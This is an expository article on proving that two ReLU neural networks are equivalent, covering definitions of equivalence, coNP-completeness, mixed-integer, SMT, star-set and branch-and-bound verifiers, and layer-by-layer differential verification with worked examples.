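# Proving That Two Neural Networks Are Equivalent: Methods and Computational Limits

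## What it means for two networks to be equivalent

A neural network is a mathematical function that depends on many numbers, called weights, which are set by training. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another, such as one score for each label the image could have. Two networks are equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs match for every input in the set. The question comes up mostly when engineers want to replace one network with another, for instance when they have already checked a large network but need a smaller one that fits on a cheap chip.

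The usual way to compare two networks is to test them by running both on a sample of inputs and looking for differences. Formal verification uses the weights to try to prove that the outputs match on every input in the set, including untested ones. Such a proof requires an exact definition of what a network computes and what counts as a match.

### ReLU networks

Most research on equivalence proofs concerns ReLU networks. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b (the biases), and applies ReLU to each coordinate of the result. Each coordinate is a neuron. The network chains several hidden layers and finishes with one more multiplication and addition, this time without ReLU. With d hidden layers, the formula is:

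```
h(0) = x
h(i) = max(0, A(i)·h(i−1) + b(i))     for i = 1, …, d
f(x) = A(d+1)·h(d) + b(d+1)
```

*Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), gives a small example of a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). The output is the sum of the first two minus the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) equals x₂, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. For the input (4, −1), the neurons give 5, 0 and 1, and the output is 5 + 0 − 1 = 4.

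Much of what follows depends on the fact that a ReLU network splits its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, in the loose sense of the word, on each. Suppose we fix which neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero). Every ReLU then either passes its input through or replaces it with zero, so each layer is an affine map, meaning a multiplication plus an addition, and a chain of affine maps is again affine. A network with s neurons has at most 2ˢ on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. The maximum network has two linear pieces, x₁ on one side of the diagonal and x₂ on the other. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in the literature, but here it matters only that the number of regions is finite.

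Two networks are equivalent if they compute the same function. Identical weights are the easiest way to achieve this, but networks with different weights can also be equivalent, so comparing weights does not settle the question. In the maximum network, we can double the weights going into the first neuron and halve the weight coming out of it without changing the output. Reordering the neurons in a layer also leaves the output unchanged. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes further cases that arise when layers are stacked. A later layer can hide part of what an earlier one computes, and the weights behind the hidden part can then vary without affecting the output.

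### An original and its copy

Usually one network is a modified copy of the other. Engineers prune a network by removing neurons or weights that contribute little. They quantize it by storing its numbers as integers instead of floating-point values, which saves memory and time but introduces small errors throughout. Often they also retrain the copy to recover accuracy. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues based one test case on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where a network that sorts particle jets into five classes would have to be very small to keep pace with the detector's data stream. They trained such networks, pruned 10 to 50 percent of the neurons, and trained the remainder for up to one more pass through the data.

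Engineers normally judge a compressed network by its accuracy, which is a weak guide to equivalence. One of the handwritten-digit classifiers in the same paper scored 96.54 percent on test images both before pruning and after the researchers had pruned 21 percent of its weights and retrained it. The standard test set for this task, MNIST, has 10,000 images, so each version gets 346 wrong. If the two versions have no errors in common, they disagree on 692 images despite having the same accuracy. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) makes a related objection, that an average can conceal particular inputs on which the compressed network does much worse.

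### Four kinds of equivalence

In the definitions below, f is the reference network, g is the other network, and X is the input region, the set of inputs that the claim covers. X is usually a box, where each input coordinate has a lower and an upper limit, or some other polytope (a bounded set described by linear inequalities). Each definition states a condition that must hold for every x in X. The last column applies that condition to a single input, for which f gives the scores (0.50, 0.49) and g gives (0.49, 0.50).

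| Kind | Demand on every x in X | Scores (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | f(x) = g(x) | Fails |
| Epsilon-equivalence | ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε | Holds for ε = 0.02 |
| Top-1 equivalence | f and g give their highest score to the same label | Fails |
| Delta-top-1 equivalence | Same label, but only where f has confidence of at least δ | No demand here for δ = 0.9 |

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. A common choice is the largest difference in any one coordinate, which is 0.01 in the example. Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the outputs. Teuber and colleagues used 0.05 for networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions and 1.0 for digit classifiers.

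The example shows that two networks can be epsilon-equivalent for a small ε and still choose different labels. Two networks can also choose the same label with very different scores, such as (1, 0) and (100, 0). Epsilon-equivalence guarantees the same label only when the reference network's top score leads every other score by at least 2ε. If no score differs by as much as ε, g must then choose the same label, because the top score falls by less than ε and every other score rises by less than ε. Smaller leads, where the label can change, occur in practice. When Teuber and colleagues checked both properties on the same digit classifiers and regions, they found cases where one held and the other did not.

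Delta-top-1 equivalence handles close calls by requiring two networks to agree on the top label only where the reference network's confidence in that label is at least δ. Classifiers usually convert scores z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the softmax function, which gives label i the value e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the e^(zⱼ), so the confidences are positive and add up to 1. For the scores (0.50, 0.49), the top label gets a confidence of only about 0.5025, so a claim with δ = 0.9 leaves this input out. The reasoning behind the definition is that pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, so plain top-1 equivalence is typically false on any large region, while a claim restricted to confident answers is more likely to be true. However, the claim depends on the reference network's own confidence. An overconfident reference network causes the claim to include unreliable answers,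 and an underconfident one leaves it covering almost no inputs.

The choice of definition also matters when engineers compress a network in stages. If a pruned copy is within ε of the original and a quantized version of that copy is within ε of the copy, the quantized network is guaranteed only to be within 2ε of the original. Exact equivalence, however, carries over through any number of stages, as does top-1 equivalence, apart from ties.

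All four definitions require a condition to hold for every x in X, and some researchers think this is too strict. A single bad input, however rare, refutes the claim. Li and colleagues point out that a compressed network that deviates on 0.5 percent of inputs fails just as one that deviates on 10 percent does. They propose certifying that the outputs stay within ε on at least a given fraction of the region, which is more informative for a designer comparing two candidates. But they measure the fraction by volume, which treats all inputs in the region as equally likely, and in practice they seldom are. This guarantee also doesn't protect against someone who deliberately searches for the exceptions.

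### Why the input region matters

A claim of equivalence means little until we know where it holds. Bollig gives a second network with the same shape as the maximum network but less tidy weights:

```
g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·max(0, 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
          + 0.84·max(0, −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
          + 0.97·max(0, 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)
          + 0.07
```

The network g returns about 3.05 for (3, 2) and about 9.03 for (4, 9), so it looks like a rough copy of the maximum function. We can prove by hand that it is close to the maximum on the triangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 10. The expressions inside the first two ReLUs are never negative there and the one inside the third is never positive, so g reduces to −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07. The maximum is x₂, so the difference is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. This lies between −0.006 and 0.07, so the two networks are epsilon-equivalent on the triangle for ε = 0.08. The bound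 fails outside the triangle at (10, −10), where the maximum is 10 and g returns 20.364.

Ideally, the region would be the set of inputs the network will receive in use, such as all photographs of road signs. Nobody knows how to write that set as a list of inequalities. Bollig makes this point about pictures of dogs and cats, and adds that if we could describe them this way, we would hardly need the network. Researchers therefore mostly prove equivalence on small boxes around chosen inputs. The digit benchmarks that Teuber and colleagues reused from earlier work start from 100 reference images. Around each image, either every pixel may change by at most 3, 4, 5 or 6 units, or between 15 and 24 selected pixels may take any value while the rest stay fixed.

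These boxes cover a tiny fraction of all possible images. An image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 255, and even the widest box of the first sort spans at most 12 units per pixel. It therefore covers at most about (12/255)⁷⁸⁴ of the space, less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Most of the space outside the box is visual noise that no one would give to a digit reader, so the small fraction matters less than it seems to, but that space also contains digits that people have yet to write. Networks with few inputs allow larger regions. For the particle-jet networks, which have 16 inputs, the same researchers attempted proofs on boxes of up to three standard deviations.

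### Samples, proofs and missing answers

Agreement on a sample proves nothing about the points in between, even inside a small region. Take one input x between 0 and 1, let f be the network that always returns 0, and let g be a network with three hidden neurons:

```
g(x) = 10,000·[max(0, x − 0.5002) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5003) + max(0, x − 0.5004)]
```

This function is 0 everywhere except between 0.5002 and 0.5004, where it rises to 1 and falls back. A tester who tries 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 finds agreement at all 1,001 points. A thousand random points all miss the spike with a probability of about 82 percent, and they would miss a narrower spike more often. Anyone who reads the weights can see where the slope changes and check those places.

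A verifier is a program that does this kind of reading systematically. Given two networks, a region and a claim, it can return a proof that the claim holds, a counterexample (an input in the region where the claim fails), or no answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false claim as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample.

A sound verifier can fail to reach an answer because it approximates to save time. Many tools compute a set that contains every output difference the two networks can produce, along with some that they cannot. If the entire set stays below ε, the claim is true. If part of it lies above ε, that part may be real or may be a by-product of the approximation, so the tool has to refine its calculation or give up. VeryDiff, the verifier that Teuber and colleagues built, refines by cutting the region into smaller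 boxes. They give no guarantee that it is complete, but in their experiments it proved more equivalences than the complete verifiers they compared it with. This is possible because a complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, and the experiments had time limits.

Researchers guard soundness more closely than any other property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, most of whose tasks concern a single network. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones. One entrant, SuperSimple, is incomplete by design. It looks for a counterexample, then tries one quick approximate proof, and answers "unknown" if neither succeeds.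 Another, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for extremes near the most promising ones, and estimates the range of the outputs from the values it finds. The estimate is never too wide, but it can be too narrow, for example if the search misses a narrow spike. Its developer therefore describes the verdict that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". Even for the other tools, soundness usually refers to exact arithmetic and does not cover rounding on real hardware.

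If one tool in the contest reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the tool with the counterexample must back up its claim, because the organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no comparably quick way to confirm that no counterexample exists. Complexity theory uses this difference to state precisely how hard it is to decide equivalence.

### P, NP and coNP

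Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. Here the size is the number of digits needed to write down both networks and the region. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists roughly equate P with the problems that are feasible to solve.

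NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Do these two networks differ somewhere in the region?" is in NP, because an input on which they differ can serve as the certificate. Finding such an input may take very long, but checking it takes only one run of each network. If the networks differ, some such input is short enough to write down, because once we fix the on/off patterns, the search becomes a problem of linear inequalities, and those have solutions of manageable length if they have any. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. "Are these two networks equivalent on the region?" is in coNP, because an input on which they differ certifies a "no". No one knows a certificate for "yes" that is short in every case.

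To show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A, theorists use a reduction, a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, because we can translate an instance of A and solve the result. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in both classes, and P would equal NP, which nearly everyone in the field believes is false.

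Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that deciding epsilon-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues (2024) extended the result to top-1 equivalence. For delta-top-1 equivalence they proved only coNP-hardness, because the usual argument that a short certificate exists does not work with the exponentials in softmax.

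The hand proof on the triangle was easy because a single on/off pattern covered the whole region. A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each has up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 10⁶⁰, and if P differs from NP, no algorithm can check every pair of networks in polynomial time. But completeness only describes the worst case. Some methods may still be fast on the pairs engineers care about, and some families of networks are easy to check. For example, Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive a polynomial-time test of exact equivalence for certain networks with two hidden layers, provided that their weights avoid special coincidences.

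## Joining two networks into one and using a general verifier

Most verifiers are built to analyze a single network, but we can use one to check equivalence by combining f and g into a larger network. This network passes the same input x to both and outputs the difference D(x) = f(x) − g(x). If every coordinate of D(x) stays strictly between −ε and ε throughout the region, f and g are epsilon-equivalent there.

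### The joined network

The joined network, also known as a product network, is itself a ReLU network. Suppose f and g both have d hidden layers, and let A′, b′ and h′ stand for the weights, biases and neuron values of g. Both halves start from the same x and compute their hidden layers as usual, and the last step combines them:

```
D(x) = A(d+1)·h(d) − A′(d+1)·h′(d) + b(d+1) − b′(d+1)
```

If g has fewer hidden layers than f, we can pad it with layers that multiply by 1 and add nothing. A hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so another ReLU leaves them unchanged. *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024) uses this padding and also has the joined network compute the size of the difference between the outputs of f and g. For numbers p and q, max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p) equals |p − q|, because at least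 one term is always zero. Summing this over all output coordinates gives a single number, and the verifier only has to check whether it can reach ε.

Habeeb and colleagues compare controllers, which need a stronger property than epsilon-equivalence. A controller's output changes the state of the machine, which is the controller's next input. Two controllers that start from the same state therefore receive slightly different inputs from the second step on. Habeeb and colleagues give the joined network two separate inputs and require the gap between the outputs to be at most L times the gap between the inputs, plus ε. For machines with linear dynamics, they prove that the gap between the two states after k steps is at most the one-step effect of ε times (1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r grows with L and with how strongly the machine amplifies differences. If r is 0.9, the factor never exceeds 10, but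 if r is 1.1, it reaches about 1,164 after 50 steps.

The maximum network and Bollig's rough copy of it make a convenient example for the ordinary case with one input. They are within 0.08 of each other on the triangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 10. Now take the whole square, where x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 10. Of the six neurons in the joined network, three never switch: two are on throughout the square and one is off. The other three are unstable, meaning that their input can be positive or negative within the region:

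```
in f:   x₁ − x₂
in g:   −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂
in g:   1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂
```

Without unstable neurons, D would be affine on the square, and we could find its largest value by checking the corners. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle these neurons.

### A ReLU as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Engineers have used such programs for decades to plan schedules and deliveries, and good commercial solvers exist. The additions and multiplications in a network are already linear. To encode a ReLU, we need one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1 and records whether the neuron is on. Let z be the neuron's input, h its output, and l and u a lower and an upper bound on z, with l < 0 < u:

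```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
a = 0 or a = 1
```

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ z rules out positive z. The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, h) with h = max(0, z).

For the second unstable neuron in the example, z runs from −1 to 11.3 on the square, so the two inequalities that contain a become h ≤ 11.3a and h ≤ z + 1 − a. At the corner (10, 0), z is −1, so setting a = 1 would require h to be at least 0 and at most −1. This is impossible, so a must be 0 and the neuron outputs 0.

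The constants l and u are the "big M" of this encoding. The encoding is correct for any l and u that are large enough in magnitude, but larger values make it slower to solve. Solvers begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an easily solved linear program. This relaxation allows values of h that the real neuron cannot produce. At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to −l·u/(u − l). This limit is about 0.92 with the bounds −1 and 11.3, and 500 with −1,000 and 1,000. With loose bounds, a solver has to fix many more of the binary variables before its estimates become useful.

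Marko Kleine Büning, Philipp Kern and Carsten Sinz applied this encoding to equivalence in 2020 with a tool called MILPEquiv. It encodes both networks with shared input variables and maximises the difference between their outputs. The networks may have different numbers of layers. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2021 that MILPEquiv worked well on small instances, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64-pixel input images and 84 ReLU neurons in total. The tool could also compute how far the inputs can move from a chosen image before equivalence fails.

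### A ReLU as a logical formula

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula that contains arithmetic has a solution. The encoding is more direct here because the formula can contain "or". Each ReLU becomes the condition that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) encodes both networks this way, then adds the limits on the inputs and the negation of the claim, for example that some pair of outputs differs by at least ε. Any solution the solver finds contains a counterexample, and if it proves that no solution exists, the networks are equivalent.

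They first ran the solver Z3 on pairs of identical networks, using a laptop. It proved all of the pairs equivalent, including two copies of a digit classifier with 5.6 million weights and biases, which took less than 27 minutes. But the running time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the formula, which suggests that Z3 hardly had to search. Two identical networks with the same input produce identical expressions, and a solver can merge these before searching.

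Z3 had much more difficulty with networks that really differed. In one set of tests, the networks took ten bits as input and output whether three or more consecutive bits were 1. With a limit of ten minutes, Z3 proved some approximate equivalences for pairs up to the size of one network with a single hidden layer of 35 neurons and another with two layers of 15. For larger pairs it found some counterexamples but proved nothing. Ten bits allow only 1,024 inputs, so running both networks on all of them would have been much faster. In another test, Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared versions of a lane-keeping controller trained for 30, 35 and 40 passes through the data. Z3 showed in about two seconds that the versions were not identical, but in ten minutes it could not determine whether their steering angles ever differ by more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees).

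In the most informative test, the researchers modified a digit classifier with 7,960 weights and biases. After they changed one of these numbers, Z3 took 30 seconds to prove that the outputs stayed within a wide tolerance. After they changed two, it reached no answer in ten minutes. The success with identical copies is therefore weak evidence that the method works on networks that are merely similar, which are the ones engineers want to compare.

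### Enumerating the linear pieces

The two networks together have finitely many linear pieces, so another exact method is to visit every piece. NNEquiv, which Teuber and colleagues presented in 2021, does this with star sets. A star set consists of all points c + G·α, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and α ranges over a polytope P. To apply an affine map to the set, NNEquiv updates c and G and leaves P unchanged. At an unstable neuron, it splits P where the neuron's input crosses zero, then sets that neuron's coordinate to zero on the negative side and leaves it unchanged on the positive side.

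NNEquiv first sends the input region through f, which splits it into pieces. It then takes the original inputs in each piece and sends them through g, which may split the piece further. On each resulting piece, the outputs of both networks are affine functions of the same α, so NNEquiv can subtract one from the other exactly and use a linear program to find the largest difference.

In the example, three unstable neurons allow eight on/off patterns. Only three of those patterns cover any area of the square, because the neurons x₁ − x₂ and 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ always switch together and the third is off only where x₁ is much larger than x₂.

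| Part of the square | g(x) − f(x) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂ | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| 0.0885x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂ | −0.006 to 0.07 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.0885x₁ | 0.07 + 0.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ | 0.011 to 0.853 |

So the networks are epsilon-equivalent on the square for ε = 0.86 but not for ε = 0.08, and the corner (10, 0) is a counterexample to the tighter claim.

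If retraining or rounding had slightly moved the line for one of the two neurons that switch together, there would be a thin extra piece between their lines. Similar networks have many such near-coincidences, which increase the number of pieces. Linear-programming solvers normally work with rounded numbers and become unreliable on very thin pieces. Teuber and colleagues saw a solver return drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. They therefore had NNEquiv confirm with exact fractions that a piece is empty before discarding it.

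Full enumeration, the exact version, took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on nine pairs of networks. The researchers reduced this to 1,553 seconds, mainly by not splitting at every unstable neuron. The faster version encloses both halves in one zonotope, a set described as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that each range from −1 to 1, and splits only where the resulting bound is too loose. The order and depth of the splits strongly affect the running time. A simulated run with the best depth for each branch computed in advance took 635 seconds, while a run using one plausible rule for guessing the depth took 19,191 seconds.

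NNEquiv did better on some pairs of networks and MILPEquiv on others. Four of the pairs came from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. NNEquiv proved each of these pairs equivalent for ε = 0.05 in 85 to 327 seconds, while MILPEquiv reached the three-hour limit on three of them. On the digit classifiers with 64 inputs, MILPEquiv was faster for four pairs out of five.

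### Branch and bound

Today's leading verifiers use branch and bound to avoid listing all the pieces. They compute a quick bound on the output D over part of the region, but this bound may be too wide. If it lies within the limits, the proof for that part is complete. Otherwise, they test some inputs for a counterexample and, if they find none, split that part in two and repeat the process on each half. Mixed-integer solvers apply the same principle to their binary variables.

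The verifier α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with straight lines. If an unstable neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, and at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The program propagates these lines through the layers to get linear lower and upper bounds on the output in terms of the input, and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten them. The β refers to further adjustable numbers that bring the constraints from earlier splits into the bounds. These computations run efficiently on graphics processors. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, with its own bounds as the big-M constants. Marabou, another well-known verifier, developed from SMT solving and relies more on linear programming, but it also splits unstable neurons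 into their two cases.

A verifier can split either the input box or a neuron. Splitting the box shrinks the range of every neuron at once, and it works well if there are few inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network gives 32 boxes, whereas halving each of the 784 pixels of a standard digit image gives 2⁷⁸⁴. A neuron also usually switches along a slanted line, so some boxes straddle that line however often we split them. Splitting a neuron into its on and off cases removes its bend. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the remaining problem is a linear program, so a verifier that splits neurons can be complete. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

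Each split replaces one problem with two. If the bounds never become tight enough to close a branch early, 20 levels of splitting produce about a million problems, and the 84 neurons of the MILPEquiv example could produce 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Joining two networks makes this worse because their unstable neurons add up. If each network has 40 unstable neurons, each has up to 2⁴⁰ patterns (about a trillion) on its own, and the joined network has up to 2⁸⁰. Since deciding epsilon-equivalence is coNP-complete, we should not expect any method to avoid such growth in every case. In practice, good bounds close most branches early, so the method's success depends on how good the bounds are.

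Verifiers can also learn from branches that fail. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 verification contest, borrows a technique from SAT solvers. When a set of on/off choices leads to a contradiction, the program records a rule forbidding that combination and skips every later branch that would break it.

### Why a network is hard to compare with its own copy

Bounds that are good for a single network can be poor for the difference between two. On the square, the maximum network returns values from 0 to 10 and its rough copy from 0.07 to 10.853. From these ranges alone, g(x) − f(x) could be anything from −9.93 to 10.853, although it actually lies between −0.006 and 0.853. The ranges for f and g are exact, but they don't reflect that both networks receive the same input, so they allow for the case where f receives (0, 0) and g receives (10, 0).

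The smallest example is one neuron compared with itself. Let f(x) = g(x) = max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1. The difference f(x) − g(x) is always 0. But if we bound each output separately, we get a range of 0 to 1 for both, which only shows that the difference is between −1 and 1.

Linear bounds do better because they keep x in the formula. With slope α = 1/2, each copy lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, so their difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 for every x and, by symmetry, at least −1/2. No other slope improves on this, and neither does the relaxed mixed-integer encoding. At x = 0, that encoding allows each output to be anything from 0 to 1/2 and does not force the two copies to take the same value. A tight description of each neuron is not enough, because we need a relation between the two neurons.

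Splitting the interval can fix this. If we cut it at 0, both copies are constantly 0 on the left and equal to x on the right, so the difference cancels exactly. But the cut has to be at exactly 0. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 2 and the verifier always halves the interval. The first cut is at 0.5, and the part that still contains 0 runs from −1 to 0.5. As the verifier keeps halving the part that contains 0, the bound on the difference there falls from 2/3 to 1/3, then 1/6, then 1/12. It gets as small as we like but never reaches 0, because none of the cuts falls at exactly 0. The verifier can therefore prove epsilon-equivalence for any positive ε, with more cuts for a smaller ε, but it can never prove exact equivalence. With hundreds of inputs and neurons, the number of cuts soon becomes unmanageable.

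Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, joined a network to an identical copy of itself and tried to prove, with two existing verifiers, ReluVal and DeepPoly, that the outputs differ by less than a small ε. Neither succeeded, although comparing the weights makes the answer obvious. ReluVal, which splits the input region, had not finished after several hours. DeepPoly computes one approximate bound without splitting, so more time would not have helped.

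As an example, the same paper compares a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each to a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the networks separately gave a range of −25.76 to 22.93 for the difference in their outputs, and joining them first narrowed this only to −21.36 to 19.13. Both halves of the joined network receive the same input x, but ReluVal replaces the output of an unstable neuron with a plain range of numbers, which loses the connection to x. Paulsen and colleagues concluded that a verifier should track the difference between the networks directly at every layer, which became the principle of differential verification.

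### General verifiers since 2024

General verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and Habeeb and Prabhakar returned to the question in *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (NASA Formal Methods Symposium, NFM 2024). They transformed the two networks so that existing single-network tools could check epsilon-equivalence. They then compared several of these tools with each other and with specialised equivalence checkers, and identified tools that suit the task. If a general verifier is good enough, engineers don't need a separate program for pairs of networks, and they benefit from every improvement to the general verifier.

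The experiments that Teuber and colleagues published later that year support part of this argument. On joined networks, α,β-CROWN proved 121 equivalences between collision-avoidance networks and 175 between digit classifiers with 784 inputs. NNEquiv, which the same group had built for this purpose, proved 37 and 0, and Marabou proved 110 and 10. So by 2024 the best general verifier had overtaken the specialised tools that reason about the two networks without tracking their difference. VeryDiff, which does track it, was still ahead, especially on the digit classifiers. Each pair consisted of a network and its pruned copy, which favours a method that exploits similar weights. The result is weaker evidence about networks with unrelated weights, such as a large network and a small one trained to imitate it.

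General verifiers have also become easier to use on pairs of networks. Until version 2.0 came out in 2026, VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification tasks, allowed only one network per task, so users had to build the joined network themselves. A single specification can now include several networks. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) lists equivalence among the classic properties that verifiers can reduce to a product of networks. Most entrants in the 2026 contest could read most of the tasks in the new format. α,β-CROWN won, and Marabou did not take part. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It combines nearly all the methods above, including mixed-integer programs, star sets, zonotopes, adjustable slopes and branch and bound.

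A tool that supports the format may still bound the two networks separately, which leaves the problem of the identical copy unsolved. PyRAT's developers report that it could handle the new tasks because its zonotopes are relational, meaning that they preserve dependencies between the inputs and the different networks. Separate ranges do not preserve such a dependency in the one-neuron example.

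## Bounding the difference between two networks layer by layer

Differential verification sends the input region through both networks at the same time. At every layer, it bounds the difference between the values of each pair of corresponding neurons, and at the last layer this gives a bound on f(x) − g(x). The method needs one rule for the step that multiplies by weights and adds biases, and another for ReLU.

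### The difference after a layer of weights

Let h and h′ be the values that a layer of f and the matching layer of g receive. The first network computes z = A·h + b and the second computes z′ = A′·h′ + b′. If we add and subtract A·h′, the difference splits into three parts:

```
z − z′ = A·h + b − A′·h′ − b′
       = A·(h − h′) + (A − A′)·h′ + (b − b′)
```

The first part is the difference from earlier layers, multiplied by the weights of f. The second is the difference this layer adds because its weights have changed, and the third is the change in the biases. The identity is exact for any two layers of the same size.

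Both networks receive the same x, so the difference starts at 0. If g is an identical copy of f, then A − A′ and b − b′ are also 0, and the difference stays 0 through every layer, however large the region is. This method can therefore prove the two networks equivalent, which the general verifiers failed to do. Paulsen and colleagues report that their tool, ReluDiff, proved an identical copy equivalent for an arbitrarily small ε in less than a second, with a single pass through the layers.

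The second part contains h′, so the verifier still has to bound the neurons of g on their own. Those bounds can be loose when A − A′ is small, because A − A′ multiplies them. If a neuron's range is too wide by 10 and its outgoing weight has changed by 0.001, the bound on the difference widens by only 0.01.

### The difference after a ReLU

ReLU never swaps the order of two numbers and never moves them further apart. If z exceeds z′ by 0.3, then max(0, z) exceeds max(0, z′) by somewhere between 0 and 0.3. The difference after a ReLU therefore lies between 0 and z − z′.

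We can often be more precise if we know the states of the two neurons. Each is on throughout the region, off throughout it, or unstable, which makes nine cases. The table gives max(0, z) − max(0, z′) for each case.

| | g's neuron off | g's neuron on | g's neuron unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **f's neuron off** | 0 | −z′ | −max(0, z′) |
| **f's neuron on** | z | z − z′ | (z − z′) − max(0, −z′) |
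| **f's neuron unstable** | max(0, z) | (z − z′) + max(0, −z) | between 0 and z − z′ |

If neither neuron is unstable, the result is linear and the verifier makes no error. If one neuron is off and the other is unstable, only the unstable neuron's ReLU matters, and the verifier can reuse the approximation it has already made for that neuron. The other three cases need a new approximation. Corresponding neurons in similar networks are usually in the same state, so most pairs fall on the diagonal of the table, where the result is 0, the old difference, or a value between the two.

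### An example with two layers

For example, a neuron in f might compute max(0, 1.00x) and a neuron in g might compute max(0, 0.98x), with x between −1 and 1. The first returns values from 0 to 1, and the second returns values from 0 to 0.98. If we bound them separately, we can conclude only that the first minus the second lies between 0 − 0.98 and 1 − 0, which gives the bound [−0.98, 1].

If we track the difference instead, the identity gives a difference before the ReLU of (1.00 − 0.98)·x = 0.02x, which lies in [−0.02, 0.02]. Both neurons are unstable, so the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and 0.02x, and the bound is still [−0.02, 0.02]. The true range is [0, 0.02], because the neurons are off whenever x is negative.

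Now let each network pass this value to a second neuron. In f it computes max(0, 2.00h − 1) and in g it computes max(0, 1.95h′ − 1). The biases are equal, so the difference before the second ReLU is:

```
2.00·(h − h′) + (2.00 − 1.95)·h′
  = 2.00·[−0.02, 0.02] + 0.05·[0, 0.98]
  = [−0.04, 0.04] + [0, 0.049]
  = [−0.04, 0.089]
```

Both second neurons are unstable too, so the bound passes through the ReLU unchanged.

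| Point in the network | Bounded separately | Difference tracked | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first ReLU | [−0.98, 1] | [−0.02, 0.02] | [0, 0.02] |
| Before the second ReLU | [−1.911, 2] | [−0.04, 0.089] | [0, 0.089] |
| After the second ReLU | [−0.911, 1] | [−0.04, 0.089] | [0, 0.089] |

The tracked bound would prove epsilon-equivalence for ε = 0.09, while the separate bounds could not prove it even for ε = 0.9. But the tracked bound also includes differences between −0.02 and 0 after the first ReLU, which cannot occur, and the second layer doubles this error. Most later work on the method tries to keep such errors small or to let them cancel.

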